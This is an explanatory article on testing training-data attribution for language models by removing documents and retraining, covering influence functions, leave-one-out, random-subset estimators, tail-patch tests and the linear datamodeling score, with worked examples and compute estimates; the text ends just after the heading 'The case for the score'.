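# Testing Training-Data Attribution by Removing Documents and Retraining

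## What does it mean to trace a capability to documents and test the claim?

Training-data attribution tries to estimate how much each document in a language model's training data contributed to something the model does. For example, if a user asks where Marie Curie was born and the model answers "Warsaw", an attribution method returns a ranked list of the training documents that supposedly gave it the answer. The direct way to check the list, called removal-and-retraining, is to delete those documents, train the model again by the same recipe and repeat the question. Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use checks that require less.

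A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge general corpus and adjust the parameters so that it assigns more probability to the tokens that actually come next. For example, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on the English part of C4, a collection of web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages and short documents (*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, 2024). Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers questions. A model's answer can have sources in the data from either stage.

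Training lowers a quantity called the loss. For a document, the loss is the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is near zero when these probabilities are close to one, and it grows as they fall. For a query, meaning a test prompt together with its answer, researchers usually compute the loss on the answer alone. Accuracy, the share of queries that the model gets right, is a coarser measure, since a model may grow less sure of an answer and still give it. The 8-billion-parameter model of Chang and colleagues correctly completed 32.4% of prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", where blind guessing would score close to zero.

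In this literature, a fact is usually a link between two things, such as (Carleton College, country, USA), and a model has the fact if it fills in the missing item. A behaviour is a way of responding that recurs across many prompts, such as refusing dangerous requests or telling distressed users that their feelings are valid. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, measured such behaviours by writing 100 questions for each one and having another language model grade the replies against a rubric. Capability is the broadest of the three terms and covers anything a model can do that a test can score. A capability can be as narrow as recalling one birthplace or as broad as reasoning about social situations or answering questions in virology. The sources of a broad capability are much harder to identify because it can't be stated in a short list of sentences.

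### The prediction inside every attribution

For a given query, an attribution method gives each training document an attribution score. High-scoring documents are called the query's proponents. The ranking implies a counterfactual claim that the model would not respond to the query as it does if it had been trained without its proponents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, describe the aim of attribution in these terms. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, judge a method by how well it predicts what a model would do if trained on a different subset of the data, which they measure with the linear datamodeling score. They also considered reading the top-ranked documents and judging whether they look right, but found this "often subjective and unreliable". In computer vision, for example, two images can look alike even though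 one has little influence on how the model treats the other.

The most literal version of the counterfactual deletes a single document. The leave-one-out score of document d for query q is the loss on q after training without d, minus the loss on q after training on everything. A positive score means the model does worse on q without d. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the idea to work by the statisticians Cook and Weisberg in 1982. Scoring a whole corpus this way takes one training run per document and one more for comparison, which would be 365 million runs for C4.

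Researchers can ask the same question about a broad capability. Ai2, the non-profit laboratory that makes the open Olmo models, describes an experiment on social reasoning by Matlin and Chakraborty. They found that literature was the category of training documents most closely tied to that ability, and had Olmo 3 "unlearn" the most influential documents in it. The model's score on SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, fell further than when they removed random documents from the same category. This supports the attribution only indirectly, because unlearning modifies a finished model, and a model that never saw the documents might have learned the ability from others.

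### How the methods assign credit

**Influence functions** estimate how the loss on a query would change if one document counted slightly more in training. In the form that Yu and colleagues use, the score is

τ(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Here d is the training document, q is the query, and τ(d, q) is the attribution score. L(d) and L(q) are the model's losses on d and q. The gradient ∇ lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes, and the transpose ᵀ turns that list from a column into a row so that the product is a single number. H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves around the trained parameters, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

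The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. ∇L(d) gives the direction in which the document pushes the parameters. Multiplying by H⁻¹ turns that push into a movement, which is large where the training loss is nearly flat and small where it curves sharply. Multiplying by ∇L(q) turns the movement into a change in the query's loss. With this sign, a positive score means that extra weight on the document would lower the query's loss. Some papers, including *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), put a minus sign in front, so a helpful document scores below zero.

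The formula has two weaknesses. It describes a tiny change in a document's weight, so using it to predict the effect of deleting the document requires linear extrapolation. Its derivation also assumes that training has reached a single best setting of the parameters. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) call this assumption unrealistic for neural networks and the link to real retraining "tenuous".

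The Hessian is also too large to use directly. Even a model with 300 million parameters, small by present standards, has a Hessian with 90 quadrillion entries. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes the problem manageable by approximating H separately for each layer of the network. It replaces the layer's share of H with two far smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the scale of the result.

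**Projected-gradient methods** compress the gradients before comparing them. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to shrink it to thousands of numbers while roughly preserving how the gradients line up. Chang and colleagues' TrackStar keeps 65,536 numbers per document and scales every gradient to the same length, because documents with unusually large gradients would otherwise appear as proponents for nearly every query. The method let them search all of C4 without first narrowing the candidates.

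**Methods that follow the training run** use checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. TracIn adds up gradient products across checkpoints. Bae and colleagues' SOURCE divides the run into segments and approximates how removing one document would change the final parameters; their experiments used six checkpoints. Following the run matters for a model with separate pretraining and fine-tuning stages, because the ordinary influence formula doesn't account for when a document appeared.

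**Text search** compares documents with the query without using any information about the model. BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and embedding search compares numerical summaries of what the texts mean.

**Judgement by a probe or a language model** is useful when nobody knows the right keywords for a behaviour. A probe is a small classifier that works on a model's internal activations. Rosser and Lee had a model write some replies that strongly showed a behaviour and others that clearly lacked it, trained a probe to tell them apart, and ran the probe over every training document. They also had a language model read each document and score it from −5 to 5 for how much it might encourage the behaviour.

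### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Fact tracing means finding the documents that state a given fact. A careful reader can do this from the text alone, without using the model. Documents labeled as stating the fact are called its annotated proponents. In T-REx, a collection of facts matched to Wikipedia sentences, Chang and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 sentences stating each fact, out of 19.6 million.

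A passage can make "Warsaw" a more likely answer without mentioning Curie, for example by showing that sentences about someone's birthplace tend to end in the name of a city. Chang and colleagues found that many of the most influential passages were of this general kind, supporting the answer by reinforcing a type of relation, a common entity or a name. They measured this influence with a tail-patch test, which gives the finished model one extra training step on a document and records how much the answer's probability rises. *Rewriting History* (2025) says that influence functions are limited because they may give high scores to documents that do not express the information. This is a limitation for tracing a fact to the documents that state it, but the high scores may still be correct as a measure of what shaped the model.

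Neither reading the corpus closely nor measuring the existing model can establish which documents must be removed for a model to lose an ability, because that question concerns a model nobody has trained yet. Yu and colleagues studied 50 facts that a small model had acquired in fine-tuning. The training set contained 11,522 examples labelled as stating one of these facts, about 230 per fact. They deleted all of those examples and fine-tuned again from the same pretrained starting point. Accuracy on the 50 facts was only 9 percentage points lower than in models retrained on all the data. Some of the remaining accuracy may be due to labelling errors, since the labels come from T-REx, an automatically compiled collection that Chang and colleagues warn contains noise. Even so, an apparently complete list of the examples stating the facts was a poor guide to which examples had to be removed for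 the model to lose them.

The confusion often comes from conflating sufficient data with necessary data. Hammoudeh and Lowd distinguish the two using coresets, small subsets of the data that are enough by themselves to train a nearly equivalent model. Most influence methods instead look for necessary data, whose removal would reduce performance even if all the other data stayed. A document can be sufficient to teach a fact without being necessary if another document also teaches it.

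### One fact in two documents

Suppose that a fact stands in documents A and B and nowhere else, and that either one is enough for the model to learn it. There are four possible training sets, each containing the rest of the corpus as well:

| Documents kept | Does the model know the fact? |
|---|---|
| A and B | Yes |
| A only | Yes |
| B only | Yes |
| Neither | No |

If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, deleting either A or B alone changes the result by 1 − 1 = 0, so each document scores zero. Deleting both changes the result by 1 − 0 = 1, because together they are the only source of the fact.

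Adding up scores cannot fix this, because no pair of scores predicts all three deletions correctly. Suppose documents A and B have scores a and b. To predict the single deletions correctly, both scores must be 0, but their sum then wrongly predicts that the model keeps the fact when both documents are removed. To predict the double deletion correctly, a + b must equal 1, so the scores cannot both be 0. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, averages each document's contribution over every order in which the two could be added. A contributes 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes after B, so it gets one half, and so does B. These scores predict the double deletion correctly but get both single deletions wrong.

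Most attribution methods are nevertheless additive, meaning they score a group by summing its members' scores. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) concludes from the mathematics that standard influence functions cannot capture interactions among the examples in a group. Hammoudeh and Lowd observe that a coherent group's influence is often larger than the sum of its members' individual influences, and A and B are the extreme case of this.

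Some evidence about how much harm this does in practice is reassuring. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) built 1,700 groups of training examples for each of five datasets, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. They compared the predicted effect of removing each group with the actual effect after retraining. The predicted and actual effects ranked the groups similarly, with rank correlations from 0.89 to 0.99, although the predictions were mostly too small. However, their models were logistic regressions, which have the single best solution that the theory requires, and their analysis shows that the agreement need not hold in general.

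Real training is also less clear-cut than this example. If researchers measure loss instead of counting right and wrong answers, deleting A may raise the loss slightly, giving A a small score rather than exactly zero, but the difficulty remains. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) points out that even when a test item is an exact copy of a training example, deleting that example may hardly alter the model's decision, because the surrounding examples already determine it. Such redundancy is normal in web text. Yu and colleagues note that a birthplace like Curie's may appear in dozens of differently worded articles, and an experimenter who deletes all but one of them may see no effect.

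### Why hazardous knowledge raises the stakes

Developers who want to keep a model from helping with dangerous tasks, such as making a biological weapon, can try to filter the relevant documents out before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, tested such filters. One of them, a blocklist, removed about 10% of the training data but did little harm to performance on most benchmarks, so the researchers concluded that filtering too little is a more common concern than filtering too much.

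A filter of this kind selects documents that look relevant, but their apparent relevance is no evidence that the dangerous ability depends on them. The same knowledge may appear in papers that use other terms, or the model may be able to assemble it from ordinary biology that no one would think of deleting. In terms of the small example, the filter may have removed A and left B. Reading the deleted documents will not reveal the mistake, because they all look like they should be removed.

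Rosser and Lee ran into this with a harmless behaviour, the use of the phrase "your feelings are valid". They deleted the 10% of fine-tuning documents that a method ranked highest and retrained the model, which used the phrase as much as before. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and a word like "feeling" or "concern", so the deleted 10% could easily have included all of them. Their experiment only covered fine-tuning on a small sample of data, and hazardous knowledge acquired in pretraining may respond quite differently to deletion. A developer can find out by training a model without the suspect documents, testing it directly for the dangerous ability, and comparing the result with that of a model trained with the same amount of text removed at random.

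## How is a removal-and-retraining experiment run?

A removal-and-retraining experiment compares models that differ only in their training data. Researchers train some models on the corpus without the credited documents and others on control versions of the corpus, then test them all on the same queries. Because training is partly random and removing any text tends to make a model slightly worse, most of the work goes into making sure that a drop in performance comes from removing those particular documents.

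### The steps

1. Pick queries that the model already answers correctly, since a model can't lose an ability it never had.
2. Score every document in the corpus against each query with the attribution method, and rank the documents.
3. Fix the removal budget before seeing any results. Several budgets, such as 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the corpus, show how quickly the ability fades.
4. Delete the removal set and nothing else.
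5. Retrain with the same architecture, learning rate and schedule, at several seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, mainly the starting parameters and the order of the documents.
6. Train two sets of control models at several seeds. The no-removal controls get the whole corpus, and the random-removal controls get the corpus minus an equal amount of text chosen at random.
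7. Test all the models on the queries and on unrelated abilities.

The two controls split the damage into two parts. Let L_cut be the average loss on a query for models trained without the credited documents, L_rand the average for the random-removal controls, and L_full the average for the no-removal controls. Then

L_cut − L_full = (L_cut − L_rand) + (L_rand − L_full)

The first bracket is the harm from removing these documents instead of others, and the second is the harm from removing that much text of any kind. If the three losses are 2.6, 2.1 and 2.0, the total harm is 0.6, of which 0.5 comes from the choice of documents.

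Most of the drop in accuracy after a removal can come from having less training data, regardless of which examples were removed. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, identified the training images that image classifiers could label correctly only by memorising them. About 32% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, scored 0.3 or more on their measure of memorisation. Removing those images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4%, while removing a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6%. Without the random-removal control, a reader would have attributed the whole drop to the loss of the memorised images, when about three quarters of it would have followed from removing a random third of the data.

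Testing unrelated abilities also guards against mistaking general damage for the loss of a specific fact. If the model gets equally worse at naming Marie Curie's birthplace and at arithmetic, the deletion has damaged the model in general, and the result is little evidence of where the fact came from.

### What spoils a result

The easiest mistake is to compare the retrained model with the original one without a no-removal control. This does most harm when the researcher has also chosen the queries using a single training run. Suppose a test has 500 queries, of which the model learns 300 at every seed and gets each of the other 200 right half the time. One run answers about 400 correctly, and the researcher keeps those 400. A second run on exactly the same data answers the 300 it always learns and about half of the other 100, which makes 350, or 87.5%. Comparing this run with the original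 would show a loss of 12.5 percentage points even though nothing had been deleted. Choosing queries that several models answer correctly reduces this error, and a no-removal control at new seeds measures what remains. Yu and colleagues measured their nine-point drop this way, against models retrained on all the data.

Unequal budgets can also make one attribution method look better than another. If two methods each delete 1,000 documents but one tends to select longer documents, it may delete twice as much text. Budgets should therefore match in tokens as well as documents. A stricter random control also matches the kind of text. Matlin and Chakraborty did this in their unlearning test by comparing influential works of literature with randomly chosen ones.

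Deletion can also shorten training. Many recipes fix the number of epochs (complete passes through the data), so removing a quarter of the corpus removes a quarter of the parameter updates. The researcher can hold the number of updates constant instead, but then the model sees each remaining document more often. Either way, a random-removal control on the same schedule has the same number of updates, so the comparison with it is still fair.

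Finally, accuracy can stay the same even when removing documents has changed the model. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and no other answer is above 0.2, the model still gives the right answer, but the loss, counting the answer as one token, rises from 0.11 to 0.69. A study of attribution needs the loss to detect that the deleted documents mattered, while a developer worried about dangerous knowledge needs the accuracy to see that the model can still do the task.

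### Leaving out one document

Leave-one-out, the simplest design, requires many training runs because it removes each document separately and repeats the retraining many times for each removal. Feldman and Zhang calculate that estimating one example's effect on accuracy with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² training runs, so n examples take about n/σ². For 50,000 images and σ = 0.1, that is 50,000 × 100, or five million runs.

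The experiment is still feasible if researchers use a small model and a small training set, and test only a sample of documents. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) did this in *LoRIF* to check a new projected-gradient method. LoRIF (Low-Rank Influence Functions) compresses each document's gradient more than LoGRA, an earlier method of the same kind, and uses the saved space to keep more detail. Li and colleagues took 1,024 sequences of 512 tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, and chose 50 at random before computing any attribution scores. At each of 50 seeds, they trained 51 copies of GPT2-small, a model with 124 million parameters. One copy was trained on all 1,024 sequences, and each of the other 50 lacked a different one of the chosen sequences, for a total of 2,550 runs. They then measured every model's loss on 487 held-out passages, which served as the queries.

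For query q and deleted sequence i, they computed

Δ(q, i) = average over seeds s of [ L(q; trained without i, seed s) − L(q; trained on everything, seed s) ]

The runs inside the brackets were paired. All 51 models at a given seed started from the same parameters and saw the data in the same order, in batches of eight. Deleting a sequence left its batch with seven, and every other sequence stayed in place. The number of parameter updates also stayed the same, at 128 per epoch for three epochs.

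Li and colleagues then compared the measured effects with the predicted ones. For each query, they ranked the 50 deleted sequences once by Δ and once by attribution score, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation over the queries was 0.397 for LoRIF (95% interval 0.385 to 0.408) and 0.365 for LoGRA (0.353 to 0.377). The intervals don't overlap, but they come from resampling the queries. Every query used the same 50 deleted sequences, so the intervals don't measure how much the result would change with a different 50.

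Seed noise limits how well any method's predictions can correlate with the measured change in loss, so a correlation of 0.4 does not necessarily mean a method is poor. If the paired difference varies between seeds with standard deviation s, its average over R seeds has a standard error of s/√R. Suppose that deleting a document raises the loss by 0.002 and that s is 0.01. In a single pair of runs, the noise is five times as large as the effect, so deleting the document may well appear to lower the loss. Averaging over 50 seeds reduces the standard error to 0.0014, and 100 seeds are needed for the effect to be twice the standard error.

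Even if none of the 50 documents had any effect, noise would still put one of them first in a ranking based on a single seed, and a researcher might then find a plausible reason why that document mattered.

The same arithmetic limits the correlation. Let V be the variance of the true effects across documents and N the variance of the noise left after averaging. A perfect attribution method would have an ordinary correlation of √(V / (V + N)) with the measured effects, and its rank correlation would be similar. If V and N were equal after 50 seeds, this limit would be 0.71. With a single seed, N would be 50 times larger and the limit would be 0.14, so a perfect method would look almost useless. V and N differ between models and corpora, but more noise always lowers the limit, so an experimenter who retrains only once for each document is likely to underrate every method.

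### Leaving out random subsets

Feldman and Zhang avoid the n/σ² cost by getting evidence about every example from every run. They train each model on a random 70% of the data and record which examples it had. The estimated influence of example i on test item q is

(share of models trained with i that get q right) − (share of models trained without i that get q right)

With 4,000 models, for instance, about 2,800 will have a particular image in their training data and 1,200 will not. If 80% of the first group and 50% of the second classify a test photograph correctly, the image's influence on that photograph is 0.3. The other training examples vary at random in both groups, so their effects tend to cancel out. A researcher can reuse the same 4,000 models for every pair of training and test images, and the number of runs needed depends only on 1/σ².

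The study used 4,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images, and 2,000 for ImageNet. Its error bound implies a typical error of no more than about 0.035 for the small images and 0.05 for ImageNet. Training each model on 70% of the data is a compromise, because larger subsets are closer to the real training set but leave fewer models trained without any given example.

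On ImageNet they found 1,641 pairs in which a training image that the model had largely memorised raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 0.15. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of those depended this strongly on just one training image. In most pairs, the two images looked obviously alike. A single training example can therefore matter a great deal when the data contain few others like it.

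This estimator measures a different quantity from leave-one-out because it averages over partial datasets. In the earlier example, a fact appears only in documents A and B, and either one is enough to teach it. Leave-one-out gives A a score of zero. With random 70% subsets, a model trained with A always learns the fact, while a model trained without A learns it only if B is included, which happens 70% of the time. A's influence is therefore 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. With half-size subsets it would be 0.5, which matches A's Shapley value. Feldman and Zhang note that this influence estimate and the Shapley value are closely related at that subset size.

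Each document's influence falls quickly as more documents teach the same fact. If k documents each suffice to teach it, one of them makes a difference only when the subset omits all the others, so its influence is 0.3 to the power k − 1. That is 0.09 for three documents, 0.008 for five and 0.00002 for ten. Even with 4,000 models, the error of 0.035 is too large to reliably distinguish a fact's five sources from irrelevant text.

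### Deleting the top-ranked documents

A random 30% deletion will almost never remove every statement of a common fact, so testing whether a particular list of proponents matters as a group requires deleting that list. Bae and colleagues did this for classifiers, using 100 test items that the model classified correctly. For each item, they removed the k training examples that an attribution method ranked as most helpful, retrained, and checked whether the new models got the item wrong on average across seeds. A better method causes more items to be misclassified at the same k. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on small image and tabular models, with random removal as the baseline. On handwritten digits, clothing images and a Parkinson's dataset, deleting the examples that their method ranked highest lowered the probability of the original answer much more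 than random deletion did.

Li and colleagues applied the design to a language model, using all 232,585 WikiText-103 training sequences and ten queries. For each query, they deleted either the highest-ranked sequences or the lowest-ranked ones, which the attribution method predicts are harmful to the query. They tested two attribution methods at four deletion budgets and retrained the model with three paired seeds after each deletion, which produced 480 retrained models.

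They reported perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The table gives the average change in the queries' perplexity relative to models trained on all the data.

| Sequences deleted | Highest-ranked, LoRIF | Highest-ranked, LoGRA | Lowest-ranked, LoRIF | Lowest-ranked, LoGRA |
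|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (0.06%) | +0.87 | +0.90 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| 2,325 (1%) | +2.87 | +2.77 | −0.68 | −0.60 |
| 23,258 (10%) | +7.87 | +7.63 | −2.65 | −2.50 |
| 58,146 (25%) | +13.11 | +12.71 | −4.25 | −4.14 |

Both methods clearly find text that matters. Influence is concentrated near the top of the ranking. The first 128 sequences make up 0.2% of the largest removal set, but removing them does about 7% as much damage as removing the whole set. The rest of the set still accounts for most of the effect, so a researcher who reads only the top few results will miss most of what supports the query.

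The two methods perform much more similarly. When the highest-ranked documents are removed, the 95% interval for the difference between the methods excludes zero only at the 25% budget, where it runs from 0.02 to 0.86. When the lowest-ranked documents are removed, LoRIF does better at the three larger budgets. Differences of this size are hard to measure precisely with ten queries.

Li and colleagues warn that the changes from the all-data models do not come only from the deleted text. They fixed the number of epochs at three, so deleting 25% of the sequences also cut the number of updates from about 87,000 to about 65,000. This does not confound the comparison between LoRIF and LoGRA, because both delete the same number of sequences, or a comparison between the two ends of one ranking. At the 25% budget, the models trained without LoRIF's highest-ranked and lowest-ranked sequences receive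 the same number of updates, yet their perplexities differ by more than 17, a gap that shorter training cannot explain. The study did not include a random deletion of the same size, which would have shown how much of the +13.11 comes from losing these particular sequences and how much from losing a quarter of the corpus.

### What the experiment costs

A common rule of thumb estimates the number of arithmetic operations in a training run as

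C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training program computes the gradients.

For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, C is 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹), or 2.1 × 10²² operations. If one processor sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a realistic rate for an Nvidia H100, the run takes about 14,600 processor-hours, or about 15 hours on a thousand processors. A hundred runs on random halves of the corpus take 1.05 × 10²² operations each and 1.05 × 10²⁴ in total, which equals 50 full training runs, or about a month on the same thousand processors. Training five models on each half to average out seed noise, as Li and colleagues did with GPT2-small, would take about five months.

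Deleting the top-ranked documents takes less compute when there is only one removal set to test. Five seeds each for the deletion, a matching random deletion and a control with no removal make 15 runs, or roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Each further query with its own removal set needs another ten runs, five without its proponents and five with a matching random deletion, but the no-removal controls can serve every query. Researchers can save runs by deleting the proponents of many queries at once, as Yu and colleagues did with their 50 facts, but then they can't tell which deletion affected which fact, or whether the deletions affected one another.

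By the same rule, the whole 2,550-run leave-one-out study took about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly one seven-thousandth of a single run of the 7-billion-parameter model. It was feasible because the model was small and the corpus was tiny. Experimenters can also repeat only the fine-tuning of a larger model. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, one five-thousandth of its pretraining, so it can be repeated many times. The result applies only to what the model learned in fine-tuning.

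### Training the finished model for one more step

The tail-patch test replaces retraining with one extra training step on the credited documents. Chang and colleagues take a separate step for each document and average the results. Li and colleagues take one step on a batch of the top-ranked documents (8 for OLMo-3-7B and 48 for Apertus-70B), which makes the test practical for very large models. On OLMo-3-7B, the documents that LoRIF chose raised the probability of the target text by 0.99%, compared with 0.55% for LoGRA's.

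The test measures the effect of an extra training step on a document the model has already trained on, which can be larger or smaller than the effect of removing the document. If documents A and B both contain a fact, an extra step on A may raise the answer's probability even though deleting A would change nothing. If the model has learned a document thoroughly, its loss on that document is near zero, so the gradient is small and another step does little, but a model that never trained on the document might not be able to give the answer.

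There is some evidence that the tail-patch test agrees with retraining. Li and colleagues compared several attribution methods on GPT2-small. Methods with higher linear datamodeling scores, which come from retraining on random subsets, also had higher tail-patch scores, except for one that compares the model's internal representations of two texts. Dagli and colleagues also ran a tail-patch test on their own method, STRIDE, which fits small adjustments to a finished model's activations to imitate training on different subsets. STRIDE had the highest linear datamodeling scores of the methods they tested on four pretrained models. They compared training steps on the examples STRIDE credited with steps on random examples. The differences in log-probability ranged from −0.0125 to +0.0055, with ten of the twelve negative and two positive. Dagli and colleagues count a negative difference as a sign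 of influence and read these results as support for their method, but the differences are too small to add much to the case for the tail-patch test.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) checked the test directly against full retraining in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. Their attribution method, DABGO, starts from a text the model has generated. It makes ten updates to one copy of the model to raise the probability of that text, and ten updates to another copy to lower it. It then ranks training passages by how much their loss differs between the two copies. The method relies on the hypothesis that a passage influences a generated text about as much as training on the text would influence the passage.

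This version of the tail-patch score measures the size of the relative change in the text's probability, so a passage that makes the text less likely counts as much as one that makes it more likely. With the top 20 passages from a corpus of literary works, the score was 471% for DABGO, 259% for an embedding search called GECKO, 104% for BM25 and 61% for TrackStar, which was run without its query-specific Hessian correction. Random passages scored 43%. Evidently, one training step on almost any passage changes these probabilities considerably, so TrackStar's 61% means little unless it is compared with the random score.

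For the retraining check, Berdoz and colleagues deleted the top 20, 50 or 100 passages for each method (0.1%, 0.3% or 0.6% of the training set) and trained new models with the same settings. Deleting DABGO's passages raised the loss on the generated text more than deleting those of the three other methods. This agrees with the tail-patch results and is some evidence that the tail-patch test, which takes less compute, correctly identifies the best method. But they used only four queries, so one unusual text could change the average considerably. They also measured the rise from the original model's loss instead of from the loss of a model retrained on all the data.

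Overlap between passages adds a further difficulty. Passages were 256 tokens long and began every 128 tokens, so nearly every token appeared in two of them. Deleting one passage leaves all of its text in its neighbours unless they are removed too. A method that tends to rank neighbouring passages together would remove more text outright, and could do better in the retraining check partly for that reason.

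### Continuing to train, with and without a document

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for researchers who have the finished model and its training data but cannot repeat the training, as often happens with models that anyone can download. The researcher continues training from the finished parameters twice, once on the full dataset and once without document i. The document's score is the difference between the two resulting models' outputs on the query, averaged over random orderings of the data.

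The first run, on the full data, serves as a no-removal control. Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so more training would change the model even if no documents were deleted. Subtracting the result of the full-data run removes that change.

Wei and colleagues say that this measures how sensitive the finished model is to a document, not how much the document contributed to it. The model already learned from the document in its original training, and leaving it out of the extra training doesn't undo that. If the model has learned a fact well, both copies will probably keep it, and the document will score near zero even if it was the only source. They also show mathematically that several gradient methods, including influence functions, approximate further training, and suggest judging these methods against further training instead of retraining from scratch. In their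 experiments, simple gradient products approximated further training well at first but got worse as it went on. Influence functions were steadier but never as accurate as the simpler products at their best.

### Unlearning, partial retraining and small models

Unlearning is meant to remove a document's effect from the finished model, typically with updates that raise the model's loss on that document. This comes closer to deletion than the tail-patch test does, and it takes very little compute. However, the updates can also damage knowledge that the document shares with other texts, which makes the document look more important than it was. Some methods limit this damage by making smaller changes to parameters that matter for the rest of the training data. Even perfect unlearning would not show what a model trained without the document would have learned from other documents.

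Another shortcut is to retrain only part of the network. Feldman and Zhang tried training just the last layer on each random subset, using features from a network already trained on all the data. This failed completely at detecting memorised examples and gave much worse estimates of influence. Most of the memorising had apparently happened in the earlier layers, which still carried the effects of the images left out of the subset.

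Small proxy models avoid this problem because they are actually trained without the deleted documents. The researcher runs the complete experiment on a small model and assumes that a large one would respond in the same way. Feldman and Zhang's work on CIFAR-100 gives this assumption some support, since networks of different designs memorised largely the same images and had largely the same high-influence pairs. The assumption is riskier for language models that differ greatly in size. A large model may learn a fact from fewer mentions, so removing enough documents to stop a small model from learning it may still leave enough for the large one. If the small model never acquires an ability that the large model has, deleting documents from the small model's training data can't show anything about where the large model got it.

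## What does the linear datamodeling score measure?

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well an attribution method predicts the results of retraining a model on random subsets of its data. For each query, it is the Spearman correlation between the method's ranking of the subsets and the ranking that retraining produces. But random subsets rarely leave out every source of a well-documented fact, so a method can score highly without identifying everything a developer would have to delete.

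### Datamodels

The score comes from work on datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022. A datamodel predicts a model's response to a query using only a list of the examples in the model's training set. The query and the training recipe are fixed, so the response depends only on that list, apart from random variation between seeds.

In a linear datamodel, each training example i has an indicator zᵢ, which is 1 if the example is in the training set and 0 if it isn't. The prediction is

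β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + βₙzₙ

where β₀ is a baseline and βᵢ is the amount that example i adds. Researchers find these coefficients by regression. They train models on many random subsets, record each model's output on the query, and choose the coefficients that predict those outputs with the smallest squared error. The version that Park and colleagues describe also penalises the coefficients' absolute sizes, which pushes most of them to zero. This suits a corpus in which most documents have little to do with any one query. The coefficients then serve as attribution scores.

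Estimating accurate datamodel coefficients may require retraining tens or even hundreds of thousands of models. Park and colleagues therefore regard datamodels as a kind of oracle, accurate but often requiring too much computation to use. Their score instead takes coefficients from any attribution method and uses retrained models only to check them, which requires about 100 to 500 models.

### Computing the score by hand

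Suppose a method gives document d the score τ(d, q) for query q. Its prediction for a subset S of the corpus is the sum of the scores of the documents in S:

g(S) = Σ τ(d, q), over all documents d in S

Researchers draw m random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ, each containing the same fraction of the corpus. They train a model on each subset and measure its output on the query, f(q; S). The score is

LDS(τ, q) = ρ( [f(q; S₁), …, f(q; Sₘ)], [g(S₁), …, g(Sₘ)] )

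where ρ is the Spearman rank correlation. A method's overall LDS is the average over queries. If the output is the loss, which helpful documents lower, researchers reverse the sign of the sum.

For example, a corpus might contain four documents. A and B each state that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, C describes Polish cities, and D is about chemistry. An attribution method gives them scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.1, respectively. A researcher trains one model on each of the six possible pairs of documents and records the probability each model assigns to "Warsaw".

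| Documents kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured probability | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.80 | 2 |
| A and C | 0.6 | 2 | 0.82 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| A and D | 0.4 | 4 | 0.70 | 4 |
| B and D | 0.3 | 5 | 0.66 | 5 |
| C and D | 0.0 | 6 | 0.05 | 6 |

When there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σδ² / (m(m² − 1)), where δ is the difference between a subset's two ranks. The ranks differ only in the first two rows, by one place each, so Σδ² = 2 and the LDS is 1 − 12/210, or about 0.94.

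The drop from 0.66 to 0.05 in the last row counts as one place in the ranking, the same as the drop from 0.70 to 0.66 above it. If the researcher had not drawn the pair C and D, the LDS over the other five subsets would have been 1 − 12/120, or 0.90. The only retraining in which the model lost the fact therefore changes the score by just 0.04.

### The case for the score

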